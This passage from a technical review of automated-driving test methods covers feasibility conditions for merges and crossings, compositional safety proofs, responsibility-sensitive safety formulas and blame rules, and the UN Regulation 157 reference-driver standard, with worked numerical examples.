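The arriving vehicle also needs a safe policy. If it starts less than 59.5 m from the stationary front vehicle, it will hit that vehicle even if the vehicle under test never moves. Li and colleagues therefore discard merges and lane changes in which this distance, x_a + x_f, is less than B(V).

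### Is it enough to arrive first?

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li and colleagues use a simpler condition for both merges and crossings. The vehicle under test only has to reach the conflict point before the arriving vehicle:

V·AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ x_a.

For the merge from 17.3 m, this cuts the critical value of x_a from 95.1 m to 35.6 m. The critical value of x_f stays at 21.8 m.

The shorter distance is unsafe in a merge. If the arriving vehicle starts 35.6 m away and holds its speed, the two cars reach the merge point together, one at 11.7 m/s and the other at 22.2 m/s, and then share a lane. The simpler condition suits routes that cross at a point and separate again. The better rule is to keep the braking term for merges and drop it only for crossings, as Li and colleagues do in their 2025 study of end-to-end autopilots.

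The 95.1 m, however, is more than the vehicles need. It leaves the arriving vehicle enough room to stop before the merge point, although the vehicle under test has passed that point by then. If both brake like Apollo from the moment the vehicle under test reaches the merge point, that vehicle stops 21.8 m farther on and the arriving vehicle stops after 59.5 m. A gap of 37.7 m plus a car length when braking starts is therefore enough to keep them apart. With a 5 m car, the critical value would be about 78 m.

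The braking term also affects how a tester can run the merge. In a crossing, the tester can script the arriving vehicle to hold its speed, but in a merge, the 2024 condition guarantees safety only if the arriving vehicle brakes when another car pulls in ahead of it. The arriving vehicle therefore needs an autopilot or at least a rule for braking. A script that kept it at the speed limit could cause a collision even in a test case that counts as safe under the condition.

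A driver at a yield sign is normally expected not to make traffic on the main road brake sharply, but the condition allows this. If a car is standing at the merge point, its travel time to that point is zero, so the critical value of x_a is just the 59.5 m that the arriving vehicle needs to stop. If the car pulls out and accelerates at 2 m/s², it takes 11 seconds to reach 22.2 m/s, and the arriving vehicle would have to start at least 123 m away to avoid braking at all. Between 59.5 and 123 m, the vehicles can avoid a collision only if the one with priority slows down. A tester who takes the traffic rules seriously should require a gap larger than the critical value.

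### Why the worst case covers milder ones

The arriving vehicle might brake early, and the front vehicle might drive off. Li and colleagues argue that the extreme case covers the thousands of combinations a tester could try. A car that can get through ahead of a vehicle travelling at the speed limit can also get through ahead of a slower one, and a car that can stop behind a stationary vehicle can also stop behind one that is moving away.

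To make this precise, they order test cases by their safe policies. Let Safe(T) be the set of all safe control policies for test case T, and let T₁ and T₂ have the same road layout and the same starting state for the vehicle under test. Then

*T₁ is at least as critical as T₂ if Safe(T₁) ⊆ Safe(T₂).*

Every policy that works in the harder case also works in the easier one. Comparing test cases by this inclusion can distinguish one with many safe policies from one with a single narrow way to avoid a collision. The looser definition in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* depends only on whether a safe policy exists, so taken literally, it makes all feasible test cases equally critical.

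The order is partial, so some test cases cannot be compared. Moving the arriving vehicle closer and the front vehicle farther away can remove some safe policies and add others.

According to Li and colleagues, changing a test case makes it at least as critical if, at every moment, the arriving vehicle is at least as close and at least as fast as before, and the front vehicle is at least as close and no faster. In the extreme case, the arriving vehicle travels at a constant speed V and the front vehicle is stationary. They say any policy that is safe in this case is also safe in the milder ones.

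A policy that is safe in the worst case is also safe in milder cases if the vehicle under test either passes ahead of the arriving vehicle (progress) or stops and stays stopped (caution). This may not hold for a policy that times the vehicle's arrival so that the other vehicle has already passed. Suppose the arriving vehicle is 100 m from a merge point. It reaches the point after 4.5 seconds at 22.2 m/s, and after 6.7 seconds at 15 m/s. If the vehicle under test slows down and reaches the merge point after 6.7 seconds, it is safe behind the faster vehicle but collides with the slower one. The claim about inclusion therefore needs to be restricted to caution and progress, which is still enough for testers.

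If a safe policy exists for a harder case, one also exists for the easier cases, but an autopilot might not follow it. An autopilot that succeeds with the arriving vehicle at 95 m may still fail at 120 m, so testers have to check the easier cases by experiment.

Li and colleagues also set an upper limit on x_a, beyond which a vehicle that holds its speed reaches the conflict point first. Under their simpler condition, this limit is V·x_e/v_e, or 38.4 m for the merge from 17.3 m. So x_a must be between 35.6 and 38.4 m for progress to be possible but require acceleration. The arriving vehicle covers those 2.8 m in about an eighth of a second. Adding the braking term moves the band to 95.1–97.9 m but does not widen it. Random sampling would seldom land in so narrow a band, so it makes sense to calculate the band first.

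### What a failed check leaves open

If a test case satisfies either the caution condition or the progress conditions, a safe policy exists, provided that the tester has the right braking and acceleration functions and the other vehicles behave as assumed. A collision then counts as a failure of the automated vehicle. The conditions are sufficient for feasibility but not necessary, so a test case that satisfies neither may still have a safe policy.

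Li and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2024 study. They calculate the critical values for a vehicle under test that approaches at the highest speed from which it can still stop, then accelerates as hard as it can until it has cleared the conflict. They also assume that the arriving vehicle drives as fast as the speed limit and the space ahead allow, and brakes only once the vehicle under test has reached the conflict. If any of this changes, a policy may succeed below the critical values. In one of their merges, Apollo approached at 15 m/s and safely went first although the arriving vehicle started only 65 m away, less than the critical value of 103.3 m. This was possible because the arriving vehicle stopped to let Apollo in.

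Gentler acceleration can also make a test case feasible. The table shows the outcomes when Apollo starts 12 m from the merge point at 10 m/s, too close to stop before reaching it.

| What Apollo does | Smallest safe x_a | Smallest safe x_f |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates as hard as it can | 85.2 m | 19.6 m |
| Holds 10 m/s | 86.2 m | 17.3 m |
| Brakes from the start and stops on the main road | 90.0 m | 5.3 m |

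The published check uses only the first row. If the arriving vehicle is 95 m away and the front vehicle is 10 m beyond the merge point, the test case fails that check, yet Apollo can avoid a collision by braking. Apollo ends up stopped on the main road, which would be bad driving if it had an alternative, but here it has none. If the arriving vehicle is 5 m farther away, the space needed in front shrinks by more than 14 m.

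In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues set a stricter condition, that safe progress is possible only if both distances reach their critical values. This is right for the arriving vehicle as long as that vehicle never slows down, because no policy reaches the conflict point sooner than full acceleration. It is wrong for the front vehicle, as the second and third rows of the table show. The 2024 account is more accurate because it describes the safe region as a union of rectangles, each with its own pair of minimum distances.

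The check also leaves out the option of merging behind the arriving vehicle without stopping. Suppose Apollo is again 12 m from the merge point at 10 m/s, and the arriving vehicle is only 15 m away at 22.2 m/s. Apollo can't stop before the merge point or reach it first. But the other vehicle passes the merge point after 0.7 seconds, while Apollo needs 1.2 seconds even if it holds its speed. If the road beyond is clear, Apollo can merge behind the other vehicle without a collision.

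The formulas treat each route as a line, so they do not account for steering. A car that cannot stop before the merge point might still pull onto the shoulder or stay at the edge of its lane.

To show that a collision was unavoidable, a tester has to rule out all of these alternatives. This is easiest at a traffic light, where the timing does not depend on what anyone else does. For example, suppose a car with Apollo's limits is travelling at 30 m/s, 98 m from the line, when the light turns yellow. It needs 99 m to stop, and even at full acceleration it covers only 96 m in the three seconds before the light turns red, so it cannot obey the light under those limits. It could stop in time if it braked harder than Apollo's settings allow.

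When other vehicles are involved, a failed check usually means the tester doesn't yet know whether a safe policy exists. To find out, the tester can calculate the critical values for several rates of acceleration and braking, or search for a safe path by computer. Until the tester knows, a collision in the test case is not evidence that the autopilot failed or that it did everything possible.

### From one conflict to a whole journey

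These formulas apply to a single, short encounter in which the vehicle under test has to give way, so the tester can fix the other vehicles' movements in advance. Longer encounters would need scripted vehicles that react to the vehicle under test. Li and colleagues think that designing such vehicles to create a difficult situation but still leave a safe way out is as hard as designing a safe autopilot.

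Under this restriction, the vehicle under test never has priority, so the method cannot show how well it responds when another road user fails to yield. As of 2024, Li and colleagues had not yet analysed roundabouts or four-way junctions. The restriction also leaves out real journeys, which contain hundreds of successive encounters.

In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) make a compositional argument, which infers the safety of the whole from the safety of its parts. They divide driving into three types of situation: following a road, merging and crossing. They argue that if every vehicle applies a safe policy in each type, it is safe on any route, under certain conditions about how one situation leads to the next. Sifakis also co-authored the test papers.

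The proof gives each vehicle a free space, which is a stretch of its route directly ahead. This space ends at the vehicle in front, at a sign or light where the vehicle may have to stop, or earlier if the speed limits require it. For a vehicle that is waiting to merge, it ends at the yield sign. Once the gap in traffic is large enough, the free space extends across the merge point to the front vehicle. The proof then has three steps:

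1. At the start, every vehicle can stop within its free space, and no two free spaces overlap.
2. In the next fraction of a second, each vehicle moves only within its own free space, so none can collide.
3. At the end of that time, every vehicle can again stop within its free space, and the spaces still do not overlap.

The third step restores the situation in the first, so the argument repeats indefinitely. The theorem is that a system of vehicles that starts in a safe state will stay safe, with no collisions or violations of the model's traffic rules.

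Keeping free spaces apart makes the conditions stricter than those for testing. At a yield-sign crossing, Bozga and Sifakis require the arriving vehicle to have room to stop after the other has left the zone. With Apollo's figures, this raises the critical value of x_a from 74 m to about 134 m. AT assumes full acceleration and ignores both the vehicle's own speed limits and its need to remain able to stop behind the front vehicle. Bozga and Sifakis replace it with a travel time, calculated step by step, that accounts for both.

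The theorem depends on four stated assumptions. First, stretches of ordinary road separate the junctions, so a vehicle never faces two conflicts at once. Second, the limit of what a vehicle can see never moves backwards, and a vehicle at the entrance to a junction can see all of it. Third, speed limits do not rise on the approach to a junction. Fourth, the autopilot updates its decisions often enough. In an example with a lowest speed limit of 5 km/h and braking at 3.4 m/s², this means at least every 0.2 seconds.

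Bozga and Sifakis call these assumptions mild, but city streets often violate the first two. Two junctions may be 20 m apart, and a lorry that pulls up beside a car can suddenly block its view. The proof does handle a view that is limited from the outset. The autopilot has to assume that a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit just beyond the point where its view of the main road ends. Suppose it can see 80 m along the main road in the merge described earlier. It would need 95.1 m to go through at 10 m/s, so it has to slow down first, even if the road is empty. A tester who knows that the road is empty should not mark the autopilot down for excessive caution.

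Other premises of the theorem matter more. A separate module has to supply a correct picture of the surroundings, so the theorem does not cover errors of perception. Every vehicle also has to obey the traffic rules and stay within its free space, so the guarantee no longer holds if even one driver is careless.

The proof also relies on additive braking, which only one of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues examined has. An Apollo car partway through a safe stop can have less than B(v) metres left, and the proof's rule would then class it as unsafe, so the third step fails for Apollo. The step works for Bozga and Sifakis's example, where the autopilot can choose maximum braking afresh at each time step.

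Li and colleagues cite the theorem in support of testing one conflict at a time. It supports their choice of situations by showing how a small number of types could cover a whole journey. But the theorem assumes policies that are safe in every situation of each type, and a test samples only some of those situations. An autopilot may pass every merge tested and still fail at a distance between two that were tested. Bozga and Sifakis avoid this problem by designing an autopilot around the policies, but in 2024 they had not yet implemented it in a simulator or extended the method to U-turns, parking and two-dimensional roads.

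## Responsibility-sensitive safety: safe distances, required responses and blame

A feasibility check establishes whether the vehicle could have avoided a collision in a particular test case. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) instead sets driving rules for everyone on the road, and whoever breaks them is to blame for a collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and automated driving, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the fact that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every collision. For example, a car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a motorway can do nothing if one of them steers into it.

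They also argue that test mileage cannot prove that a car is safe enough. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Demonstrating this on the road would take about thirty billion miles, and testers would have to start again after every software change. So they looked for rules with a mathematical proof that a car following them never causes a collision.

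Hasuo's introduction to the theory, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), lists the five principles behind the rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where they cannot see, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

### The safe following distance

Suppose a follower drives behind a leader in the same lane, at speeds v_r and v_f. The leader may brake suddenly, and the follower needs enough room to stop without hitting it. Apart from the speeds, four figures determine how much room that is:

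- *ρ*, the follower's response time.
- *a*, the hardest the follower might accelerate during that time.
- *b_min*, the least braking the follower must apply afterwards.
- *b_max*, the hardest braking to expect from the leader.

The parameter b_min is the braking rate the follower commits to in an emergency, which Hasuo describes as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The name is misleading because the car can usually brake harder.

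In the worst case, the follower accelerates throughout its response time. It covers v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ, from which it needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) metres to stop. The leader brakes as hard as it can and stops after v_f²/(2b_max) metres. The follower's total must not exceed the leader's by more than the gap between them, so the safe distance is

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)).

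For example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second and the acceleration is 2 m/s². The follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s².

1. The follower covers 20 + 1 = 21 m before it brakes and is then travelling at 22 m/s.
2. It needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop.
3. The leader stops in 20²/16 = 25 m.
4. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, or 2.8 seconds of driving.

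The formula compares only the cars' final positions, so a separate argument must show that they do not touch on the way. Hasuo supplies one for the case where b_max is greater than b_min. The leader then loses speed faster than the follower, so once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the follower stops. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end. This reasoning fails if the follower brakes harder than the leader. For example, if a follower at 20 m/s starts braking at 8 m/s² at the same moment as a leader at 15 m/s starts braking at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the gap shrinks by 3.1 m before their speeds match.

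### Danger, the proper response and blame

Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, with no longitudinal distance between them. RSS therefore also defines a safe lateral distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both the longitudinal and lateral distances are too short.

The lateral distance has the same form as the following distance, except that each car might drift towards the other. Let w be the speed at which a car is moving sideways towards its neighbour, α the most it might accelerate sideways during the response time, and β the rate at which it then slows its sideways movement. Before it stops drifting, the car covers

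s(w) = wρ + αρ²/2 + (w + αρ)²/(2β).

The safe lateral distance is a small margin for cars wobbling within their lanes, plus s(w₁) + s(w₂) if that sum is positive. Suppose one car drifts towards its neighbour at 0.5 m/s while the neighbour drives straight. With a response time of 1 second, α = 0.2 m/s² and β = 0.8 m/s², the drifting car needs 0.91 m and its neighbour 0.13 m, so the safe distance is just over a metre plus the margin.

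When a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a *proper response*, which depends on the distance that became unsafe last. If the following distance became unsafe last, the follower may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. The leader may brake, but no harder than *b_max*. If the lateral distance became unsafe last, each car must stop moving sideways towards the other. If the cars are driving towards each other, both must brake to a standstill, but the one on the correct side of the road may brake more gently.

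When a car cuts in, the duty to respond depends on whether the longitudinal or lateral distance became unsafe last. Suppose the vehicle under test is driving straight at 20 m/s and another car at the same speed moves into its lane 30 m ahead. The longitudinal distance was already below the safe distance of 56.5 m while the other car was in the next lane. The lateral distance became unsafe last, so the car changing lanes has the duty to respond. An oracle that measured only the longitudinal gap would wrongly fail the vehicle under test.

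Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold a road user responsible for a collision if it did not carry out its proper response. In an early version of their paper, they instead assigned blame by what happened at the moment the distance became unsafe. If nobody had cut in, the rear car was to blame. After an unsafe cut-in, both cars were to blame, unless one was clearly nearer the centre of the lane and was not moving sideways faster than the other. A tester who uses RSS to assign blame therefore has to say which version applies.

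### Right of way and hidden road users

Where two routes meet, one usually has priority. The distance to the junction is safe if the car without priority could accelerate for its response time, brake at b_min and still stop short of the other route. At 10 m/s, with the figures in the example, the car needs 11 m for the response time and 18 m for braking, or 29 m in total. An Apollo car can stop from that speed in 17.3 m, so one 20 m from the junction can still choose caution, although it fails this RSS condition.

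The distance is also safe if one car is ahead and the other has room to stop behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include this condition so that a car without priority can still merge in dense traffic. It also obliges a driver with a green light to brake for a car stuck in the junction, as long as there is room to stop.

Hidden road users are harder to deal with. A driver pulling out of a car park beside a tall building cannot see whether anything is coming, and could never leave if they had to allow for a hidden car travelling at any speed. RSS lets the driver assume that hidden cars keep to a reasonable speed, which depends on the road and on who has priority. The driver must edge out slowly enough not to cut in unsafely on any hidden car that keeps to that speed.

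The rule for pedestrians changed between versions. In the early version, a car that hit a pedestrian was to blame unless it had stopped, the pedestrian ran into its side, or the pedestrian was moving faster than a set limit. In the later version, a driver may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step into the car's path. The car could follow a policy of slowing down in advance in such a test case, but the later version does not require it.

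These assumptions can lead to a collision with nobody to blame. Suppose three cars are in one lane of a motorway, and the front car has broken down. The middle driver swerves at the last moment, and the rear driver, who could not see the stationary car, runs into it. The rear driver kept a safe distance from the middle car and was entitled to assume that it would brake for any obstacle. The middle driver broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is clearly responsible.

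### Why a car that keeps the rules never causes a collision

The proof is by induction over short time steps. At each step, the follower may choose any acceleration that leaves a safe distance at the next step, even if the leader brakes at b_max. If no such choice exists, the follower must brake.

Suppose the follower starts at a safe distance. Each time it finds a permitted acceleration, the next state is also safe. If it finds none, it brakes until it finds one again. This braking starts from a safe distance, which by definition means that it avoids a collision. The follower therefore never hits the leader, and it only needs to check one step ahead.

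Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to all the traffic around the car. They call a state safe if an emergency response, braking fully and straightening up in the lane, would not lead to a collision for which the car is to blame. A car that moves only from one safe state to another can always fall back on this response. Bozga and Sifakis use the same kind of argument for their free spaces. There are no collisions if every road user complies, but if only one does, the proof guarantees only that this road user will not be to blame.

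The link to feasibility is that the proof needs a safe response to be available at every moment. Let A be the set of movements that the rules allow other road users to make. A feasible test case needs only a policy that is safe for its one given s. The RSS condition is stronger:

*RSS-safe: there exists a response p such that (p, s) is safe for every s in A.*

A test case that starts in an RSS-safe state is therefore feasible whenever the other road users follow the rules. A feasible test case need not start in an RSS-safe state, because a policy that works when the other road users follow one script may fail when they follow another.

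The vehicle must also be able to carry out the required response. Apollo matches a constant 4 m/s² when it stops from 20 m/s but falls short of it at lower speeds. With b_min set at 4 m/s², the formula would therefore assume braking that Apollo's settings do not provide, and the proof would not apply. Using the vehicle's real braking profile in the calculation fixes this. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper, does so for driver assistance in human-driven cars. It replaces the original braking profile, which suits a robot, and keeps the guarantee.

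### Where RSS and the existence check disagree

A following vehicle can break the RSS rule and still have an easy way to avoid a collision. The table shows the gap needed at 20 m/s if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s².

| What the follower does | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Accelerates for 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² (the RSS worst case) | 56.5 m |
| Accelerates for 1 s, then brakes at 8 m/s² | 26.3 m |
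| Holds its speed for 1 s, then brakes at 8 m/s² | 20 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² at once | none |

A follower that closes to 30 m and does not brake breaks the rule, although harder braking could still prevent a collision. It breaks the rule even if the leader never brakes and there is no collision. The existence check doesn't assess such a run because it applies only to collisions. RSS is more useful here because it identifies dangerous driving before anyone gets hurt.

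The existence check is more useful when the tester has created the danger. Suppose a test case starts with both cars at 20 m/s and only 5 m apart. The leader immediately brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower can brake at no more than 6 m/s². The leader stops in 25 m and the follower in 33.3 m, so the follower needs a gap of at least 8.3 m. With no room to steer, the test case is infeasible. Under the early definition of blame, the follower would be at fault for being too close, even though the tester put it there. Under the later definition, both drivers might respond properly and still collide, because the proof that rules out collisions assumes the cars start at a safe distance. A tester who uses RSS to assign blame should therefore start every test case in a safe state.

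RSS can also excuse a collision that the follower could have avoided. Suppose the follower keeps a gap of 60 m at 20 m/s, and the leader runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead. The follower reacts after 1 second, brakes at the required 4 m/s² and hits the wreck at 8.9 m/s. It has met its basic duty, because RSS does not require it to allow for a leader that stops faster than b_max. But braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it after 45 m.

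Under the fifth principle, if another road user has not responded properly and a legal evasive manoeuvre exists, the car must carry it out, so the follower here has to brake harder. But the manoeuvre only has to work on a simple prediction, in which the other car keeps its present acceleration until it stops, and it must respect the proper response owed to everyone else. A follower therefore does not have to swerve towards a car in the next lane if that would make the lateral distance unsafe. If that car happened to move away just in time, a search given the other cars' future movements would find that the swerve would have worked, but RSS would still not blame the follower for staying in its lane.

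### Formal proofs and rules with a goal

The original proofs combine formulas with informal principles, and several researchers have tried to make the proofs exact. Hasuo defines an RSS rule as a condition that a computer can check from present positions and speeds, paired with a proper response. If the condition holds, the response must not lead to a collision, and the car must respect the five principles while carrying it out. The safety proof assumes that other road users behave responsibly, and the second requirement entitles them to assume the same of this car.

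Each rule covers only one type of traffic situation, so every other type needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo expects this to take enormous effort but thinks it worthwhile, because each rule needs to be proved only once. Meanwhile, a car can use the rules it has as a backup. A complex autopilot normally drives the car, and a simple controller takes over with the proper response whenever a rule's condition is about to fail. In situations without a rule, the autopilot drives without this backup.

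*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem-proving software KeYmaera X to prove that the RSS rule for driving in one direction is safe and optimal. It then turns the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so testers can compare simulated cars with the model. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a logic of obligation and permission, in which drivers may be assertive but must not be aggressive.

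The original rules only prevent collisions. A car that has to pull over in an emergency also needs to reach the hard shoulder, and braking to a halt in its own lane will not get it there. Hasuo and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, therefore add a goal to each rule. They write it in a form that computer scientists use to prove programs correct:

{A} α {B} : S.

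If condition A holds at the start and the car carries out manoeuvre α, then B holds at the end and the safety condition S holds throughout. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes working backwards through the pull-over case. The engineer starts from the final goal and calculates what must be true before the last manoeuvre. That condition becomes part of the goal of the preceding manoeuvre, and so on back to the car's present lane. In the experiments by Hasuo and colleagues, the resulting rules prevented collisions and got the car to its goal. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to junctions.

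Condition A is a feasibility condition, like those for merging and crossing, because it guarantees that a safe policy exists and specifies one. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a car that doesn't meet it may still be able to reach the shoulder another way.

### Rights-based responsibility

Li and colleagues base their test method on a related principle, which they call rights-based responsibility. Each vehicle is responsible only for driving safely within its own free space, as in Bozga and Sifakis's proof.

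Unlike RSS, this does not assume that the car in front needs any distance to stop. A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, so it must stay 50 m behind the vehicle ahead to stop within its free space. RSS subtracts the 25 m that the leader needs to stop, so with no response time it would require only 25 m. A car that keeps to its free space can stop even if the leader runs into a lorry, without relying on the fifth principle.

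Rights-based responsibility requires less of a vehicle than RSS does when someone else breaks the rules. If another driver enters the free space illegally, that driver is responsible, and the principle does not explicitly require the vehicle to compensate for the mistake. RSS does require this, so a vehicle can be blamed under RSS for failing to brake even when someone else created the danger.

### A standard for the assumptions

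RSS works only if people agree on how hard a lead car may brake and how fast a hidden car may be going. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, addressed this question in its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's working group, the standard gives a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. It does not prescribe the RSS formulas, and a white paper by IEEE (2023) describes how several safety models use such assumptions.

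The working group has since added two documents. Amendment 2846a, dated May 2026 in a status report by IEEE (2026), covers more situations and more kinds of road user. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from April 2025, explains how to apply the assumptions and find suitable values for them. It warns that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE lists no further projects in progress, though the group planned to take proposals for new ones at a workshop in July 2026.

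### RSS as an oracle and as a source of tests

With RSS, an oracle can assess more than whether a collision occurred. Hasuo suggests scoring a run by the margin by which the car satisfies the safety conditions, so that a negative score marks a violation. More refined scores also depend on whether the car gave its proper response when required, which avoids penalising it for another vehicle's cut-in. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses the division into safe and dangerous situations to assess driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle.

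Safe distances are less suitable for deciding which test cases to generate. A generator that rejected every situation with a gap shorter than the safe distance would discard most of the difficult but fair tests, such as a gap of 30 m at 20 m/s. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *ScenePilot* and replace the cautious assumptions in the formulas, setting the response time to zero and letting both cars brake as hard as they physically can. They also add a term for the case in which the gap is smallest before the cars stop, and they allow for how far the car could move sideways in the time left. The resulting score is negative when, by their calculation, no combination of braking and steering could prevent a collision.

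Their generator trains the surrounding cars to cause trouble for the autopilot while keeping that score from falling too low, so it searches for test cases that a better autopilot would have passed. It raised the collision rate by 6.2 percentage points compared with earlier generators, and autopilots that Ruan and colleagues retrained on its test cases crashed less often.

The score still rests on one worst-case assumption, that the car in front brakes fully. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the follower can brake at 6 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s², the braking limit is 8.3 m. But a gap of 5 m is safe if the script has the leader hold its speed. A negative score therefore shows that the follower could not avoid a collision if the leader made an emergency stop, which the script may not include.

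*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* instead uses RSS after the test, as one of three standards for deciding whether a collision was avoidable. By the RSS standard, 97.1% of the collisions its generator produced in city traffic were avoidable. In some collisions, the car could not have stopped by the RSS standard but could have by the other two.

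### Objections and replies

Most criticism of RSS concerns its input values. The proof holds for any values that describe what the cars really do, but the safe distance changes greatly with them. In the table, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and each row changes the original example in one respect.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 34.1 m |
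| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| Follower can brake at only 2 m/s² | 117 m |
| Leader can brake at only 4.9 m/s² | 40.7 m |

The 0.3-second response time comes from a calibration, cited by Hasuo, on recordings of everyday driving. A car that keeps a 40 m gap complies with the rule under that figure but breaks it under the first figure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values. That makes the choice public, which is an advantage over a standard hidden in an autopilot's settings, but blame then depends partly on a political decision.

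Friction makes the choice harder. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a car has to know the state of the road, its own brakes and the car ahead to use the formulas, and that all of these vary widely. In the last two rows of the table, rain that limits the leader's braking shortens the safe distance, but an icy patch under the follower alone more than doubles it. A car that always allowed for the worst combination could hardly drive in traffic.

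They solve this by dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own values, instead of putting probability distributions through the formulas. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right set. This is easier to manage than a single worst case, but the guarantee fails if the car classifies ice as wet tarmac.

Critics also find RSS too cautious, and the original paper gives them some support. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that drivers could not be expected to keep 45 m from the car ahead at 30 m/s, because people on motorways often keep much less. Yet with the 0.3-second response time and the braking figures from the example, their own formula requires 70 m at that speed. They reply to the criticism that their cars have driven naturally in complex merges while obeying the rules, which would require less cautious values than these. Hasuo mentions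 that the distance could also be shortened by letting the proper response include a swerve. If the rules are too cautious, the test oracle wrongly fails an autopilot for following at a distance that most people would consider normal.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car which applies RSS will never cause an accident. This is a claim about blame, and the car may still be in collisions caused by people who break the rules. Hasuo accepts that RSS cannot eliminate accidents while human drivers share the road, and sees its value in showing who was liable.

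RSS can assign blame wrongly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a driver may help other road users by departing from the proper response. For example, a driver who ought to brake might accelerate instead, to leave room for a car that is skidding in from the side. The fifth principle does not cover this, since an evasive manoeuvre must begin within the limits of the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added that restriction so that avoiding one collision would not cause another. It makes cars more predictable to each other, but if the driver who accelerated then hits someone, RSS assigns the blame regardless of whether braking would have ended worse.

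## Reference drivers as the standard of what was avoidable

RSS assigns blame to whoever broke a driving rule. Another approach is to put a competent driver in the same position and see whether the collision still happens. The tester runs a reference driver model on the test case with everyone else's movements unchanged. If *p_ref* is the policy that this reference driver follows and *s* the movements of the other road users, then

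*the collision is avoidable by the reference driver if and only if (p_ref, s) contains no collision.*

A test case is feasible if any safe policy exists, but under a reference-driver standard, a collision counts as avoidable only if the modelled driver would have avoided it. The driver model also sets how much time to allow for noticing a hazard and reacting to it.

### What the UN regulation requires

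The best-known legal form of this standard is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. They must not cause "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

For a few situations, the regulation defines this duty in numbers. When a slower car cuts in and holds its speed, the system must avoid a collision if the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision was long enough. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, *w*. It must exceed w/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by w gives a distance:

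gap > w²/(2 × 6) + 0.35w.

The first term is the distance needed to remove the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the second is the distance lost during a 0.35-second delay. The condition is therefore a stopping-distance check that uses the same figures for every manufacturer, so a developer cannot make the check easier to pass by programming gentler braking.

For other cases, an annex bases the line between preventable and unpreventable on how a "competent and careful human driver" performs in simulation. The original 2021 text had "skilled and attentive" instead, as quoted in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023). The annex presents its two driver models as guidance, both in its title and in its text, which states that guidance "can be taken" from them. The models help to interpret the general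 duty and the cut-in condition, which are binding. The version with both models took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists later proposals on matters such as data storage and transitional provisions.

The UN rules of June 2026, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, cover automated driving much more widely. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, confirms that they still require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. However, the standard now has a different role. According to a GlobalAutoRegs record of a March 2026 meeting, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle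 is safe enough) and monitoring of vehicles in use. A manufacturer that wants to compare a particular collision with the human standard still needs a model of the human driver.

### The Japanese careful driver

The first model in the annex matches one from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA). It represents an attentive driver who can brake but does not steer. In a cut-in, the driver goes through four stages:

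1. *Perceiving.* The driver notices the cut-in once the other car has moved 0.375 m sideways from the centre of its lane. Cars wander that far in normal driving, so a smaller movement is no warning.
2. *Judging.* The driver takes 0.4 seconds to decide that the situation is dangerous. JAMA took this figure from experiments with people.
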